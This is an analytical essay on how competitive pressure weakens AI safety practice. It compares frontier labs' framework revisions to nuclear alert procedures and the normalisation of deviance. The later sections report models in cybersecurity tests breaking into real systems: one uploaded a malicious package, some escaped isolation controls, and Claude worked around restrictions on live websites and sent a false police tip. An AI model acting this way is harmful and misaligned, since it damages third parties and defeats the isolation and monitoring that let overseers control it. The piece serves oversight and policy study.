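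SAC could check the display against data directly from satellites and some radars, which showed no attack. About three minutes after the false warning began, NORAD also reported that it had detected nothing. Yet 21 minutes later, an officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. When the fault recurred three days later, SAC kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the other command centres had ended their conference.

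People made all of these decisions, so the episode would have satisfied a rule requiring human control. To their credit, they never came close to ordering a launch. But Podvig thinks the procedures were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and that it outweighed the evidence in front of the officers. He asks what would have happened if the officers had instead been looking at an assessment from an advanced AI system. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. The officers in 1980 could at least see that their numbers made no sense, but their checklists had no step for saying they did not trust the machine.

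## AI developers under competitive pressure

Companies building the most advanced AI models also work in a hurry, because each fears that a rival will release something better first. Some have declared their own alerts, though no authority declares one for the whole industry. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had issued a "code red" after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A month later, the Times described slides in which Google proposed a "green lane" for quicker ethics reviews and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in December 2025, as Google's models caught up.

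The plan in the Google slides resembles a DEFCON change because it responded to a threat with faster approval and looser limits. But competition continues after a code red ends, so a force that stays at high readiness for years, as SAC's missiles did by the late 1960s, may be a better comparison. The risk then depends mostly on how long the alert lasts. With the invented figures used earlier, a year of alert carries a 1.8 percent risk, 500 times the risk in a year of peace.

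A permanent state of readiness gives people time to build lasting safeguards, as the Air Force did when it added coded locks. It also makes the danger harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same companies in a calm period.

### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder linked these reports to the new safety rules that OpenAI published a few days later. Those rules, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), say that OpenAI can now improve models more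 often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives".

Both sides could be right, depending on how much faster the new tests are. Suppose that a certain kind of flaw takes testers d days to find on average. The chance that they find it within t days is then roughly

1 − e^(−t/d)

If d is 60, a six-month test finds the flaw 95 percent of the time and a one-week test finds it 11 percent of the time. If automation makes the search ten times faster, the one-week test finds it 69 percent of the time. The search would have to be about 26 times faster for the one-week test to match the six-month test. Automation probably achieves that speedup for flaws that testers already know how to look for. It helps less with flaws like the one that emerged two months into the work on GPT-4, because somebody first has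 to think of the right question.

Shorter tests may also be reasonable if each new version differs little from the last. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new model. Later versions need another full assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for safety. This saves effort, but developers must then rely on a lighter check to detect when several small improvements add up to a large one.

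In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. That reason is plausible, but the longer interval also means that a model can change for longer before anyone examines it fully.

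There is fair evidence that testing at OpenAI became shorter, and weaker evidence that it became worse. Even a hasty release is usually less tightly coupled than a missile launch, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered its users. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives up this option, since others may already have copies.

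### What the safety frameworks permit when a rival moves

Each of these companies has a safety framework, a largely voluntary document that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival.

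Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its older policy included an unconditional commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The rewritten policy, announced on 24 February, drops that commitment (Anthropic, 2026). According to Firstpost, the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

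Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. The change resembles Eisenhower's instructions more than the improvisation at Malmstrom, because Anthropic wrote the exception in advance and published the reason.

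The current version, dated 8 July 2026, still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

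Google's version, dated 17 April 2026, considers competitors as part of the ordinary assessment rather than in a separate clause. Google decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable partly by looking at models that are already public. It reasons that if these are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model adds little risk. Its rationale is similar to Anthropic's, that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless all the relevant companies adopt them. For models that could speed up AI research, the corresponding test omits the wording about rival models, but Google can accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models.

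| Company and date | What a rival's conduct can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its safeguard requirements | It must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether it is committed to delay a highly capable model | It says it may still pause when no commitment applies |
| Google, April 2026 | How much risk of misuse it attributes to its own release | It must still judge the remaining risk acceptable |

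All three documents support the safeguards claim as far as written rules go, because they let protection depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's firmest promises apply when competitive pressure is lowest. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs declared the DEFCON level that relaxed the rules for fighter squadrons, whereas an AI company decides for itself whether a rival has been careless enough to justify relaxing safeguards, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. A written permission to relax safeguards does not show that a company has relaxed them, just as the Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons does not show that anyone has used it.

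Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise has some force, because a pause by one company may do little good if others catch up within months and take fewer precautions. But every company can make the same argument, and each is likely to think itself the most careful. If they all act on it, none of them will pause, even if they would all prefer a slower race.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than a competitor would help stop a downward spiral. If two companies both kept to this rule, they could not take turns lowering their standards, because they can't each be more protective than the other. This depends on each company being able to judge the other's safeguards, which are partly secret.

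Google's reasoning holds if a criminal needs only one unguarded model and can already download one, because a second then adds almost nothing. But if each model would enable one attempted attack in ten, and the models succeed and fail independently, a second model raises the chance of success from 10 to 19 percent. Even in the first case, once two unguarded models are available, neither company can reduce the risk much by restoring its own safeguards, so the same reasoning that made it easy to relax them gives each company little reason to restore them.

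### Learning or drift

A safety rule can weaken over several years without anyone facing an emergency. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach becomes normal practice. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. By the night before Challenger's last launch, those who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe.

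In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI companies. They look for four mechanisms, first in the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and then in AI development.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. False assurance arises when people treat a run without disasters as proof of safety. In structural secrecy, the division of labour keeps warnings from those who could act on them. Outside oversight can also lose its independence, as when Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that write their own safety policies, run their own tests and decide whether they have passed.

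Perrow blamed the Three Mile Island accident on the plant's design. Barkett and colleagues emphasise the years of informal workarounds that preceded it, and they regard the two explanations as complementary. If they are right, a company could follow all its safety procedures and still drift towards disaster, because the procedures would have changed over time.

We can't estimate how likely that is from the three disasters. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how these mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. If 90 percent of organisations that had a disaster showed all four mechanisms beforehand, but 80 percent of safe organisations show them too, finding them in an AI company multiplies the odds of disaster by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If 10 percent of safe organisations show them,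 it multiplies the odds by nine. Nobody knows the real percentage for safe organisations. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found such dynamics in every industry it examined, including aviation and rail. They take this as support, but it may mean that the mechanisms are too common to predict much.

They also argue that AI companies are in a worse position because mechanisms that occurred separately in the earlier disasters now occur together. This is hard to reconcile with their own accounts of those disasters, in which Challenger involved both production pressure and false assurance, and Boeing involved both competition and weak oversight.

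One useful proposal for telling learning from drift is to look at when a company changes its policy. Changes that follow a new discovery about safety suggest learning, while loosening when competition increases suggests drift. Anthropic publishes an unusually full record of its policy revisions, which allows a rough first test.

| Date | Change in Anthropic's policy | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
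| October 2024 | Comprehensive assessments every six months instead of three | Looser | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
| May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | The threats in question do not call for it |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause, but new public risk reports | Mixed | One company cannot control the overall risk |
| April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company can request outside reviews | Stricter | None stated |
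| July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, see fully unredacted risk reports | Looser | Sensitive information and a growing company |

Only the February change openly concerns competitors. Several others loosen a requirement and present the change as a result of learning. Those reasons may be sound, but a company under pressure could describe a convenient change in the same way. The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first applied that security standard, to its model Claude Opus 4, so it took effect just as the rule was about to become a burden. Such timing is better evidence than the stated reason, though five revisions at one company are too few to establish whether competitive pressure drove the changes.

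OpenAI's next revision may offer a clearer test. In August 2026 the company began rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The immediate causes were a security incident and the growing abilities of its own models, which suggests that the company is learning. Whether the new rules are stricter will matter more than what prompted them. On 1 September OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Who applies the rules is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

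### Tests that reached live systems

Like the Air Force at Vandenberg in 1962, AI companies have let tests mix with live systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

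*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. Two small faults had to coincide for the incidents to happen. If the barrier had worked, the models would have attacked only a simulation, and more cautious models might have stopped when they noticed that the targets were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

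OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test in which the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, whereas in Anthropic's incident that barrier was missing. OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

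These accident pathways did not exist when models were too weak to break into anything. OpenAI's framework similarly distinguishes "High" capabilities, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from "Critical" capabilities, which could introduce new ones. In the earlier notation, High capabilities raise the pᵢ and Critical capabilities add qⱼ.

The incidents show a confusion between test and live systems, but they do not show that competition created these ways for accidents to happen. By the criterion used for the 1962 cases, the same steps could have happened without a race. A company without rivals would also want to know whether its model could hack, and it could misconfigure a test or underestimate the model. Anthropic's incidents were disclosed within a few weeks of one another partly because people had begun to look for them.

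Competition might have contributed indirectly, by making models more capable faster than companies improved their test sites. The best place to look for evidence of this is OpenAI's monitoring, which was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined the monitoring system that OpenAI used in July and found that it did not at first cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error. Monitoring is expensive, so a company in a race has a reason to leave it off, but Pachocki did not give cost as the reason.

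### AI agents under pressure

Pressure might also affect the models directly. A company that uses AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can give them deadlines and limited resources, just as it does its staff. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether this makes agents more willing to do harm. It uses nearly 6,000 simulated scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and the uncontrolled spread of AI systems. In each one, a model has a task and can choose between safe tools and harmful ones. The researchers then make it harder to keep using the safe tools by applying six kinds of pressure, each at 55 levels of intensity.

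*PropensityBench* scores how often a model chooses a harmful tool. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent under pressure. That figure alone does not show that pressure was the cause, because some models choose harmful tools without it. Comparing each model's scores with and without pressure is more informative, and *PropensityBench* reports that even models with a low starting score became much more likely to choose the harmful tool. More capable models were not reliably safer. The models also relied heavily on obvious signs of harm and reasoned poorly about consequences, which suggests that they would choose a dangerous tool more often if it had an innocent name.

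An agent in an office would rarely face such a stark choice. The benchmark measures how often a model takes a harmful option when it has one, but the number of accidents also depends on how often real work presents such options. The tools were simulated, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that believes its actions are real. Models can also mistake real conditions for a test, as in Anthropic's incidents, where its models did real damage while discounting the evidence that they had left the simulation. The models in the experiment are more than a year old, and later ones may behave better or worse.

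Even so, the experiment is relevant to the idea that extra care can offset the risks of haste. A model may not take such care unless its developers train it to slow down under pressure and check that it does. To show that competition leads to harmful choices, researchers would also need evidence that companies in a race give their agents harsher deadlines or more dangerous tools, which the benchmark does not examine.

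### Safety measures that cost something

Competition does not always override caution, since some companies have accepted delays or weaker models for the sake of safety. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next model, and was slowing work on it. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as signs of growing risk. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also reports that the stated aim was safety.

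OpenAI's new monitoring examines every piece of text that a model processes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 percent to the computing work, so a job that took ten days on the same machines would take about twelve. The company made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The extra work is a real disadvantage in a race, but the monitoring also loosens coupling a little by giving people a chance to intervene. An agent can do a great deal in half an hour, however, so the alarm may come only in time to limit the damage. OpenAI also introduced the measures after an embarrassing break-in, when doing nothing would have harmed the company too.

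In October 2026, Anthropic took the broader step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it considered the effects minimal. The suspension closes the pathway while it lasts, but makes the tests less realistic. High-reliability theory would lead us to expect such a stop, but it came late. In one case, in July, a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

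When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot was competing for users with other makers of open models and could have advertised the higher score. The loss was modest, since the previous model had scored 33 percent and the new one kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, after which it could no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. Removing dangerous knowledge before release was one of the few safeguards that would still work, at least until somebody trained the model on the missing material.
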